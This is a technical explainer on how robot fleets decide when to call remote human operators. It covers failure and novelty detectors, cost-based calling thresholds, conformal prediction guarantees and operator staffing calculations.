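To measure **novelty**, engineers train five policies on random samples of human demonstrations. For each state *s*, the software computes the variance of each action component across the five policies, then averages these variances to get Novelty(*s*).

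**Task risk.** A separate network, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its own policy, π_r. During training, the target for *Q* is:

- 1, if *s* is a goal state;
- *γ* × *Q*(*s′*, π_r(*s′*)) otherwise, where *s′* is the next state and *γ* is 0.9999.

The state just before the goal gets a target of 0.9999, and each earlier state's target is based on the value of the state after it. A robot certain to succeed in 100 steps would score about 0.99. Task risk is 1 − *Q*. The training data include the robot's unaided test runs, so the network can also learn from failures. It only needs to separate riskier states from safer ones, which is easier than estimating the probability exactly.

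The robot calls the operator if Novelty(*s*) > *δ_h* or Risk(*s*, π_r(*s*)) > *β_h*. High novelty alone triggers a call because the risk estimate is unreliable in states unlike those the network has trained on.

Control returns to the robot only if the squared difference between the operator's action and the policy's is below *δ_r* and the risk is below *β_r*.

The company chooses a call budget, *α*, which is the share of timesteps at which it wants the robot to call. The software then sets the thresholds for calling, *β_h* and *δ_h*, at the values that only a share *α* of the robot's past states exceeded. The thresholds for handing back control are *β_r*, the median risk of past states, and *δ_r*, the average difference between the policy's and the operator's actions while the operator had control.

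Suppose the robot has visited 10,000 states and should call the operator in about 1% of them. The software sorts the states by risk and sets the threshold for calling at about the hundredth-highest value, perhaps 0.40. The robot then calls at a risk of 0.41, and the operator keeps control until the risk falls below the median, perhaps 0.10, and the policy's choices are close to the operator's.

Handing control back to the robot has a stricter threshold than calling the operator. If the robot resumed control at a risk of 0.39, a slight increase would push the risk over 0.40 and trigger another call. A longer intervention gets the robot well clear of the trouble, and the operator has to switch in and out less often.

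The budget is approximate because the novelty and risk tests can each use up to 1% of timesteps, or almost 2% together. In the main simulated experiment, novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of timesteps and risk in 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%. The thresholds also pick out roughly the worst 1% of states however often the policy fails, so a weak policy may call for help too rarely and a strong one may call when it doesn't need to.

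In that experiment, a robot arm picked up a ring and threaded it over a cylinder. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 runs alone and in all 20 runs where it could call for help. Each algorithm trained its own policy, so differences between algorithms reflect both how well the policy does the task and how well the robot detects that it needs help. The fairest comparison is between two cut-down versions of ThriftyDAgger whose policies each succeeded in 49 of 100 runs alone. With help available, the version that measured only novelty succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, and the version that measured only risk succeeded in 12 of 20. Novelty seems to have been the more useful signal for this task, though 20 runs is a small sample.

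### The burden on the operator

A method that calls less often isn't necessarily less work. Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*)

Here *C* is the expected number of switches from robot to operator in a run, *L* is the delay caused by switching to the operator and back, and *I* is the average length of an intervention. Both *L* and *I* are in timesteps, with one action per timestep.

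In successful training runs of the ring task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 operator actions per run, SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 interventions and 19.8 actions, and LazyDAgger averaged 1.46 interventions and 13.2 actions. If each intervention adds a burden equivalent to *L* actions, the total burden per run is about 43.6 + 0.88*L* for ThriftyDAgger and 19.8 + 3.89*L* for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore has a lower burden than SafeDAgger when *L* exceeds about 8, but a lower burden than LazyDAgger only when *L* exceeds about 52.

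If each action takes a second, an operator could easily lose eight seconds per call putting down other work, understanding the scene and later returning to that work. Losing 52 seconds on every call is less plausible. ThriftyDAgger may well have taken more human time than LazyDAgger in training, but it produced a policy that succeeded more often alone.

### Ten people and three simulated robots

Hoque and colleagues also tested the algorithms on ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics. Each participant supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between calls, the participants played a card-matching game, which represented other work that needs concentration. When a chime sounded, they left the game and steered whichever robot had called first.

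Participants used each of four algorithms for 350 timesteps, in random order. One of them, HG-DAgger, was human-gated, so while using it they watched all three robots instead of playing the game. The table shows the averages.

| Algorithm | Interventions | Operator actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Robot idle time (timesteps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game | Not given |
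| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

The paper reports that ThriftyDAgger increased human performance by 58% and robot performance by 80% compared with "the next best algorithm", LazyDAgger. Human performance here means how well people did at a card game between calls, not how well they steered the robots. With ThriftyDAgger, participants found 33.0 pairs of cards instead of 20.9, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks instead of 5.1.

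In this study, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions and fewer operator actions than LazyDAgger, so it placed less burden on the operator whatever the switching delay. Participants reported similar mental load and frustration with the two methods. They found SafeDAgger frustrating because the robots kept calling for help in very similar situations, and they struggled to watch three robots at once with HG-DAgger.

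The study is good evidence that the choice of detector affects how much other work an operator can do. It is weaker evidence about real buildings because it had few participants and its simulation advanced one operator action at a time, which probably made slow reactions less harmful than they would be in practice.

### Mistakes the robot cannot undo

A robot could also call when it is about to do something it cannot reverse. Jiang and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Xie and colleagues that requests help in potentially irreversible states. Calling at that point is attractive because irreversible mistakes often lead to hard resets. A robot near the top of a staircase has much more reason to call than one that has dropped a sponge on the floor.

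But irreversibility is different from failure. A robot whose vacuum hose has caught on a chair can keep tugging at it without doing anything irreversible. Many irreversible actions, such as pouring milk into tea, are a normal part of the job, so a detector that treated them all as trouble would call the operator even when the robot was working correctly.

### Predicting the next few seconds

Sirius-Fleet, a system built by Liu and colleagues, is designed to raise an alarm before anything goes wrong. It uses a world model, a network that learns from recordings how a scene tends to change. The model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding and predicts the next embeddings from the recent ones. It is also trained to reconstruct the images, so that the embeddings keep fine visual detail. While the robot is working, the model samples 20 possible futures as embeddings,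 without generating images, and passes them to two detectors.

One detector is a failure classifier whose training examples of failure are recordings from just before a person intervened, so it learns to recognise the kinds of trouble that people noticed. If operators regularly overlooked a dripping tap, the labels would not teach the classifier to notice one. The other detector measures novelty as the distance from a predicted embedding to the nearest cluster of embeddings from earlier runs. The distance that triggers a call grows as people intervene less often.

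To test the detectors, the researchers had a person watch entire runs and intervene whenever the robot seemed to be in trouble, then compared those moments with the detectors' predictions. The two detectors together matched the person with 99% accuracy for setting up a coffee mug, but only 45% for turning off a tap. On the tap task, the novelty detector alone was 11% accurate.

These mismatches don't show up in the overall success rate. In the last round of tests, robots with an operator on call completed about 96% of tasks, both in simulation and on a real arm. The policy alone completed 40% in simulation and 72% on the real arm. A company that published only the 96% figure would reveal little about how well its robots recognised when they needed help.

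Liu and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on five simulated kitchen tasks, where it did worse than their own system, Sirius-Fleet. They concluded that its risk network needs a lot of data and often fails to generalise. In the one run they plotted, ThriftyDAgger flagged no clear errors. They were testing a competitor, but the result suggests that a success estimate that worked for one ring and one cylinder may not work in varied kitchens. Their own tests used five operators, one type of arm and slow tasks that an operator could easily correct.

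### Whether an operator could improve matters

A robot may be in trouble that an operator can't fix, or can't fix quickly enough. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, designed a policy for when to call an operator that takes this into account. It predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and with help.

The robot explores tunnels and other difficult ground, and the operator helps by placing a waypoint for it to drive to. At each timestep, a network takes in the robot's recent speed, movement, newly explored area and time since the last call, along with a map of nearby obstacles. It outputs one value for continuing alone and another for calling the operator, and the robot takes the option with the higher value. The same network also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help. Learning to make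 these predictions shapes what the network extracts from its inputs, though the predictions don't directly determine the decision.

The researchers trained the network on 134 recorded episodes from a simulator, cut into more than 99,000 overlapping or separate sequences of 100 timesteps. The reward is +1 for a timestep in which the explored area grows and −1 otherwise. A call that leads to an intervention and then to progress earns

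1 + 10 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ))

where Δ is the increase in explored area. Even a tiny increase earns about 6, and a large one earns up to 11. A call followed by an intervention but no progress costs 1. So does a call that nobody answers if the robot then gets going by itself.

This reward has a weakness, because the robot might have made the same progress without the operator. The researchers therefore replayed 40 situations in the simulator, once with help and once without. With help, the robot explored 7.7 m² more on average (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²).

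They compared the policy with three baselines in simulation:

- the no-progress timer, with thresholds tuned on separate episodes;
- a simple rule that calls when predicted progress alone is below 0.2 and predicted progress with help is above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- LinUCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the best estimated immediate reward, plus a bonus for uncertainty.

With simulated novice operators, the robot explored 217 m² under the new policy, about 206 m² under LinUCB, 205 m² under the simple rule and 190 m² with the timer. Most of the benefit seems to come from predicting whether the robot can manage alone. The robot explored 216 m² when the network predicted only this, and 204 m² when it predicted only the value of help. Predicting both did increase the area explored in the 10 seconds after a call, from 8.1 to 12.0 m².

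Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, outdoors. Each did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with the timer and one with the learned policy. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it constantly. The robot explored 569 m² without alerts, 596 m² with the timer and 678 m² with the learned policy. The learned policy sent 10.7 alerts per session and the timer sent 17.0. Workload scores were lowest with the learned policy, but participants did not rate its alerts as significantly more useful or trust the robot significantly more.

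With the learned policy, 63% of calls led to an intervention and measurable progress, compared with 47% for the timer. The participants were mostly novices, and they compared the policy only with the timer, not with the stronger baselines. The study covered only one robot doing one task.

A company adapting the idea for a building would need to be careful when the policy predicts that help would be of little use. A waypoint won't help a robot that needs a hard reset, so a policy like this might not call, even though the robot can't continue without a person.

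### Detecting failures in VLAs

A VLA can attempt tasks that nobody trained it on, so engineers can't collect failures for each one in advance. *SAFE* looks for signs of failure inside the VLA. At each step, a small network reads the numbers in the VLA's last layer, just before they are turned into an action, and outputs a failure score. The network learns from successful and failed rollouts on some tasks, and the researchers test it on others. Running the network adds less than a millisecond per step.

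The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the better version of *SAFE* averaged 78% on unseen tasks. The best alternative, which compared the same internal numbers with those from past successes and failures, averaged 74%. Using the variance across ten sampled actions as the failure score gave an average of 71%. The VLA's confidence in its own output predicted failure poorly, with averages of 54% to 62% depending on how the researchers calculated confidence.

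On a real robot arm, however, no detector exceeded 64% on unseen tasks. The researchers suspect that failures across the 13 real tasks, which ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, were too varied to share a common pattern. The policies, OpenVLA and two versions of π0, date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may fail differently.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system that trains without examples of failure. It learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs too far from them. The paper tests it on smaller policies, not VLAs, and reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. When the best-scoring method is picked separately for each test, balanced accuracy averages about 76% in simulation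 and 74% on real robots.

Detectors with the same balanced accuracy of 76% can behave very differently. One might catch 90% of failures but wrongly flag 38% of successful runs, which would send operators many unnecessary calls. Another might wrongly flag only 10% of successful runs but catch just 62% of failures, which would leave many robots without help.

Changed conditions could cause many more false alarms. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal calibration, which uses past successful runs to limit the share of successes that trigger an alarm. That limit holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. Most detectors became less accurate when the researchers crumpled the towel the robot was supposed to fold, or when they had the robot wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. In some cases the detectors flagged most runs, including many or nearly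 all of the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a company would first have to collect those runs. *SAFE* had a milder problem, with more false alarms than intended in three of its five sets of tests.

There is little evidence on early warning. Both papers measure the time of an alarm from the start of the run, which does not show how long before the failure it came. In simulation, some of *SAFE*'s alarms may have come before the moment a person marked as the failure. In its examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. In FAIL-Detect's examples, the alarm similarly comes as a part slips or a fold fails. Such an alarm can still keep the robot from wasting the next ten minutes, but it comes too late to prevent damage such as a broken glass.

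Another approach, called STAC, compares successive plans. Many policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts have changed. In principle this solves the chair problem, because a policy that is evenly split between left and right in both rounds produces a similar mix of plans each time. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC needed 256 samples and 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own method, and it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

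Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because failures are rare in a robot that works well. Suppose a fleet does 1,000 chores and fails at 50 of them. A detector that catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 24% of successes would make 38 justified calls and 228 needless ones, so only one call in seven would be for a real failure. Raising the detector's threshold would cut the needless calls, but it would also miss more of the 50 failures.

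## Choose the threshold for calling

A detector gives the robot a number, such as a 12% chance of failing, but the company has to decide how high that number must be before the robot calls. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a call budget, which controls how often the robot calls but doesn't ensure that the calls are worth making. To judge that, the company has to compare the cost of a call with the cost of a failure.

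### The expected-cost rule

Let *p_a* be the probability that the robot fails if it carries on alone, *p_h* the probability that it fails with an operator's help, and *F* the cost of a failure. A call costs *c* in operator time, and waiting for an answer costs *w*. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p_a* × *F*, while calling has an expected cost of *p_h* × *F* + *c* + *w*. The robot should therefore call when

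(*p_a* − *p_h*) × *F* > *c* + *w*

Suppose a failure, such as spilling a box of cereal, is 20 times as bad as calling the operator and waiting. The call is worth making if the operator would reduce the risk of failure by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points.

The rule depends on how much the operator would reduce the risk, so a high risk alone does not justify a call. A robot with a 30% chance of failing to free a hose should not call an operator who would fail 28% of the time, because the improvement is worth only 0.4 units. A robot with an 8% risk should call if the operator would cut it to 1%, because that improvement is worth 1.4 units. A robot that called whenever task risk passed 20% would make the wrong choice in both cases.

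*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule to a learning agent that can pay for advice from a language model. The agent estimates the benefit of asking, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the remainder covers the price. If the margin is large enough, every question the agent asks is worth its price, and any worthwhile question it skips would have brought a net gain of less than twice the margin.

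The rule treats each call separately, and the same paper warns that it can perform arbitrarily badly when one call affects later ones. For example, a robot might lose 0.1 units each time it fumbles with an unfamiliar cupboard handle. An operator's advice has an 80% chance of cutting that loss to 0.02. Used once, the advice saves about 0.06 units on average, far too little to justify a call. If the fleet can reuse it on 40 such handles, it saves about 2.6 units, and the call is worth making. A call can also be worth less than the rule suggests, if it delays a more urgent one.

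### Why the rule fails for rare, severe injuries

If a failure means a serious injury, the company might set its cost at 100,000 times the cost of a call. A call is then worth making if it reduces the risk of failure by more than 1 in 100,000. To apply this rule, the robot would have to distinguish a risk of 2 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Nobody could show that a learned detector does this, because engineers would need about 2.4 million chores at each level of risk to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference, by a standard sample-size calculation. They would need about 300,000 chores without an injury even to show with 95% confidence that the overall injury rate is below 1 in 100,000, far more than Tau's couple of hundred cleanings. An update to the policy could also make the earlier records a poor guide to the new risk.

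An error margin does not solve the problem. If the estimated reduction in risk could be wrong by one percentage point, the estimated benefit of a call could be wrong by 1,000 units. If the company subtracts this margin from the estimated benefit, the robot calls only when help seems to prevent an injury at least 1% of the time, but if the company adds it to be cautious about injuries, the robot calls almost constantly.

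The robot therefore needs fixed limits for rare, severe harms, based on the worst plausible injury. For example, it should never carry a hot drink in an open cup, whatever risk the detector estimates. Within those limits, the expected-cost rule is useful for mistakes such as dropping a box or folding a towel badly. The choice of threshold also raises a question of fairness, because the company saves money when the robot doesn't call, but a resident or visitor may be injured.

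### How false alarms affect operators

In the earlier example, only one call in seven was for a real failure. A better detector would still produce mostly false alarms if failures were rarer. Suppose a robot would fail at 10 of 1,000 tasks. The detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the tasks that would have gone well:

- 0.90 × 10 = 9 justified calls;
- 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 needless calls.

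The operator receives about 58 calls, of which 9 (about 15%) are real. If engineers improve the policy so that it fails only once in 1,000 tasks but don't change the detector, the operator still gets about 51 calls, and on average fewer than one is real. Improving only the policy makes each call less likely to be real. For half the calls to be real at the original failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

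Answering calls can be worthwhile even when most are false alarms. Suppose each failure is a loss of 20 units and each call a loss of 1. Never calling would lose 200 units per 1,000 tasks. Answering every call would lose about 78, from 58 calls and one missed failure, if the operator always prevented the failures that the detector caught.

That calculation assumes that the operator checks the last call as carefully as the first. An operator who has found nothing wrong in ten calls in a row may glance at the next one and tell the robot to continue. If operators dismissed three of the nine real calls this way, the total cost would rise to about 138 units and calling would lose half its benefit.

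Jiang and colleagues warn that too many requests can cause alert fatigue, but that operators can lose track of what the robot is doing if there are too few. In their outdoor study, the average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 51.5 without alerts, 43.8 with the no-progress timer and 39.5 with the learned policy. Participants therefore reported a lower workload with the timer than without alerts, even though many of its alerts were unhelpful. They said that alerts helped most when they were busy with their other task. But the sessions lasted ten minutes, which is too short to show whether people start ignoring alerts over a whole shift.

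### Conformal prediction, step by step

Sometimes a robot needs to ask what a person wants, such as when someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that makes a language-model planner ask for help when more than one next step remains plausible.

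The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.

These scores are unreliable, because a language model can give a wrong answer a high probability. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 85%, it works as follows:

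1. Engineers collect 400 example situations, called the calibration set, and a person marks the right option in each.
2. For each example, the software computes 1 minus the score of the right option. A high value means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
3. The software sorts the 400 values from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, called *q*. The position is 401 × 0.85, rounded up.
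4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

If *q* is 0.80, the software keeps options that score at least 0.20. With the two bowls, "plastic bowl" might score 0.50 and "metal bowl" 0.35, so both stay in the set and the robot asks. If there were only a plastic bowl, that option might score 0.95 and the robot would go ahead.

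The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its value is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 341 in 401 chance, just over 85%, of being no higher than *q*, and in those cases the set contains the right option.

This argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate. Poor scores only make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often. In a kitchen test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 language model and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E. With help, it reached the right plan 87% of the time using either model. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so a robot using a current model might ask less often.

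*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner's language model to need help less often, and reports substantially fewer requests than with other fine-tuning methods.

### What KnowNo's guarantee covers

The 85% guarantee is an average over situations like those in the calibration set, so the success rate for a particular kind of request can be lower. If 5% of requests involved the microwave, the robot could choose the wrong bowl for all of them and still meet the target by being right in about 90% of other cases. The average also counts putting a metal bowl in a microwave and putting a sponge in the wrong drawer as equal mistakes.

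The true rate also depends partly on luck in choosing the examples. With 400 examples, the steps above and a target of 85%, an unlucky calibration set could leave the true rate near 81%. Ren and colleagues correct for this by aiming higher, so that a calibration set has a 99% chance of meeting the target. In this case, the software has to aim for about 89%.

The guarantee also depends on three things outside the language model: the text describing the scene must be correct, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer correctly. If the camera software fails to report that a bowl is metal, the planner may not ask for help. In the kitchen test, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only about three-quarters of the time. If the robot called in 67% of cases and operators answered 5% of those calls wrongly, success would fall by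 about another 3 percentage points.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem of rare injuries either. With 400 examples, the lowest error rate it can guarantee without always asking for help is 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. Guaranteeing 0.001% would take about 100,000 labelled examples. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 one-step examples in about 1.5 hours, so labelling 100,000 at that speed would take about 375 hours, and the guarantee would still hold only on average.

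Chores with several steps need a different calculation. The robot's first action affects what it faces next, so the steps are not independent examples from the same source. Errors also add up. If the robot's set of options had an 85% chance of including the right one at each of five independent steps, all five sets would include the right option only 44% of the time.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. They score each example sequence by the lowest score the model gave the right option at any step. If that step passes the threshold, so do all the others, and the 85% applies to the whole chore. They tested this on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's partly hidden preferences. The target was 75%, and the robot completed the task in 74% of 50 runs, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of runs.

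### New buildings and updated policies

The guarantee can fail in a new building because the situations there may differ from those in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the standard method includes the right answer too rarely when hard cases become more common. Suppose half the calibration examples came from tidy flats, where the prediction set contains the right answer 95% of the time, and half from cluttered flats, where the figure is 75%. The average is 85%, but it drops to 77% in a building where nine flats in ten are cluttered.

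One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new building, but the company then needs to know what the building is like. *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead uses robust conformal prediction, which keeps the guarantee for any change up to a size that engineers choose in advance. The guarantee does not cover a building that differs by more than that.

The robot can also adjust its threshold as it works. Online versions of conformal prediction widen the set after a miss and narrow it slightly after a success, so that the long-run error rate approaches the target. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts this to robots that receive human feedback only some of the time. The robot asks for more feedback when the person's behaviour changes, such as when a resident starts folding towels differently. However, the robot may have to make mistakes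 in the new building before its threshold adjusts.

It is also hard to tell when a change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested standard change-detection methods on business data from around the COVID-19 pandemic. The methods detected a change in every task but could not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it continued to work. An online method restored the target rate but produced much less informative prediction sets, which would make a robot call an operator more often.

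Updating the policy can break the guarantee even in the same building. If the new policy makes the robot reach for glasses from above instead of from the side, the robot will fail in different ways. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a circular version of this problem. Changing a safety margin changes how the controlled agents behave, which can invalidate the guarantee that engineers used to set the margin.

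Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, handle updates by limiting how far a new policy can depart from an older one known to be safe. They start with records of what the safe policy did and which actions broke a rule. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take an action, each recorded violation involving that action counts three times. The software uses these weighted records to cap the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking an action to the old policy's. During operation, it rejects some of the new policy's proposed actions to stay within the cap.

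The tests covered medical questions, experiment selection and the design of biological molecules, but not robots. The method requires the probability that each policy will choose each action, which not every robot policy can provide. It also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it could cover a change of policy within the same building but not a move to a new one.

### What theory says about asking to avoid catastrophe

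All these methods begin with examples, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that starts with no data and can ask a mentor what to do. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a single vehicle crash.

At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor to choose the action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all steps. The product matters because small risks add up over many steps, just as small failure rates do over a long chore.

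The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor over the whole period while asking in a smaller and smaller share of steps. For this, the agent has to be able to apply an answer from one situation to similar ones. The paper calls this local generalization and defines it as

|*μ*(*x*, *π_m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π_m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x′*‖

Here *μ* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *π_m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between situations *x* and *x′*, and *L* is a constant. If the two situations are close, then using the mentor's action for *x′* in situation *x* can add only a small risk.

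The first main result is that, under this assumption, an agent that asks for help in an ever smaller share of steps is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one gives no clue about the right action in the next.

Suppose there are 10,000 such sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks about only 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess between two actions, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. If *L* is 1, each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the agent's chance of making all million decisions without a catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

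The positive result applies when the mentor's policy comes from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows the policies that have best matched the mentor's answers so far. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of steps *T* grows, the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

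The share of steps at which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. The upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound after a million decisions is 10% of steps if *n* is 1, but 72% if *n* is 10. With ten measurements, the bound reaches 10% only after 10⁴² decisions. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

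In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to settings where an action changes, possibly permanently, which situations the agent meets later. Their agent must also do its job nearly as well as the mentor, so it can't stay safe by doing nothing useful. The new bound on questions is lower, at about 53% of a million decisions with ten measurements. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

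### How far the theory fits a building full of people

The theory supports designing a robot to follow its learned policy in familiar situations and call a human operator in unfamiliar ones. It also shows why a company should not expect the number of calls to fall quickly while the robot is still encountering new kinds of situations.

Several of the theory's assumptions don't hold in a building. It assumes the mentor answers before anything else happens, but a remote operator's answer may come after a collision. It also measures the agent against the mentor, which doesn't ensure safety if the mentor makes dangerous mistakes. A remote operator who sees through cameras may well make some, as NEO's near-fall under human control suggests.

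The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. A living room with a baby asleep under a blanket may look almost identical to an empty one, but the safe action is different. Local generalization holds only if the robot's software represents those two rooms as far apart, which requires it to have already detected the baby. The 2025 paper also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, but a robot pushing open a fire door can't see what is on the other side.

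An operator may not be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that a capable mentor can be too costly or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that can decline to act in unfamiliar situations instead of asking for help. This works for a robot that has not yet picked up a glass vase, since it can leave the vase on the shelf, but not for a robot halfway up a staircase, which has no safe way to do nothing.

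## Decide how many operators the fleet needs

The calling threshold largely determines how often robots call for help, and the company needs enough operators to answer those calls. The number of operators also affects when a robot should call, because busy operators take longer to answer and the calling rule counts that delay against calling.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve. Crandall and colleagues calculated it in 2005 from the time a robot can run unattended, *N*, and the time one intervention takes, *I*:

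fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

While one robot runs unattended, the operator can help *N*/*I* others before the first needs help again. Olsen and Wood used a similar ratio a year earlier, dividing the time a robot stays active by the time a person spends interacting with it.

If a robot calls every two hours and an intervention takes 3 minutes, the robot runs unattended for the other 117 minutes, and the fan-out is 117/3 + 1 = 40. By this measure, a fleet of 100 robots needs 2.5 operators, so three look like enough.

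The ratio is too optimistic because it is accurate only if each call arrives just as the last one ends. Robots get stuck at irregular times. If two call in the same minute, one may have to wait, even if the operator was idle for the previous ten minutes.

The ratio also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand a new scene. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the context-switch cost and proposes a language model that summarises a vehicle's situation for the operator. In the paper's tests, the model took about 4.4 seconds to produce the summary.

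### How long a robot waits

Engineers can estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, developed for telephone exchanges. Its inputs include the load, *a*, which is the average number of operators the calls would keep busy. In the example, 100 robots make 50 calls an hour in total and each call takes 3 minutes (0.05 hours), so *a* = 50 × 0.05 = 2.5.

With *c* operators, the probability that a robot has to wait is

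*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where

- *S* is the sum of *a^k* / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1, and represents the situations in which at least one operator is free;
- *X* is (*a^c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and represents those in which all of them are busy.

The mean wait is *P* × *I* / (*c* − *a*).

With three operators, *S* = 1 + 2.5 + 3.125 = 6.625 and *X* = 2.604 × 6 = 15.625. The probability of waiting is 15.625 / 22.25, or 70%. Robots that wait spend an average of 3 / (3 − 2.5) = 6 minutes in the queue, so the mean wait over all calls is 0.70 × 6, or about 4.2 minutes.

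| Operators | Share of time each is busy | Robots that have to wait | Mean wait | Waits over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 4.2 minutes | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 38 seconds | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 9 seconds | 2% |

Adding a fourth operator makes by far the biggest difference. The fleet makes 400 calls in an eight-hour shift, and with three operators the robots spend a total of about 28 hours waiting for answers. A fourth operator cuts that to about 4 hours, and a fifth to about 1. The fifth costs eight hours of wages to save about three hours of robot time, which is poor value if the robots wait harmlessly beside a wall but may be good value if they tend to get stuck in corridors.

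Operators' spare time keeps the waits short, so cutting staff because they are idle for more than a third of the shift would make the waits longer. With three operators, a 10% increase in calls raises the mean wait from 4.2 minutes to about 10. A company could easily cause that increase in calls by lowering its calling threshold without adding staff.

### What the formula assumes

Erlang C assumes that calls are independent and arrive at random times, at the same average rate all day. It also assumes that intervention times vary randomly around their average, and that every operator can handle every call.

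Erlang C also assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many robots are already stuck. In a real fleet, a robot in the queue makes no new calls, so the formula somewhat overestimates the wait, especially when the queue is long. If each robot calls after two hours of running time, a version of the model for a fixed fleet of 100 gives a mean wait of about 2.5 minutes with three operators and 30 seconds with four.

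Other errors make it too optimistic. If the operator needs an extra 30 seconds to understand each scene, the load rises to 2.9, and the mean wait with four operators rises from 38 to about 92 seconds. Demand also varies over the day. Waymo, the robotaxi company, tracks requests for help by city and time of day to plan its staffing. A company that cleans homes would probably need more operators at 11 a.m. than at midnight.

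The average intervention can also get longer as the robots improve. Suppose half of the 50 hourly calls take 1 minute and half take 5. If a better policy eliminates all the short ones, calls fall by 50%, but the load falls only from 2.5 to about 2.1.

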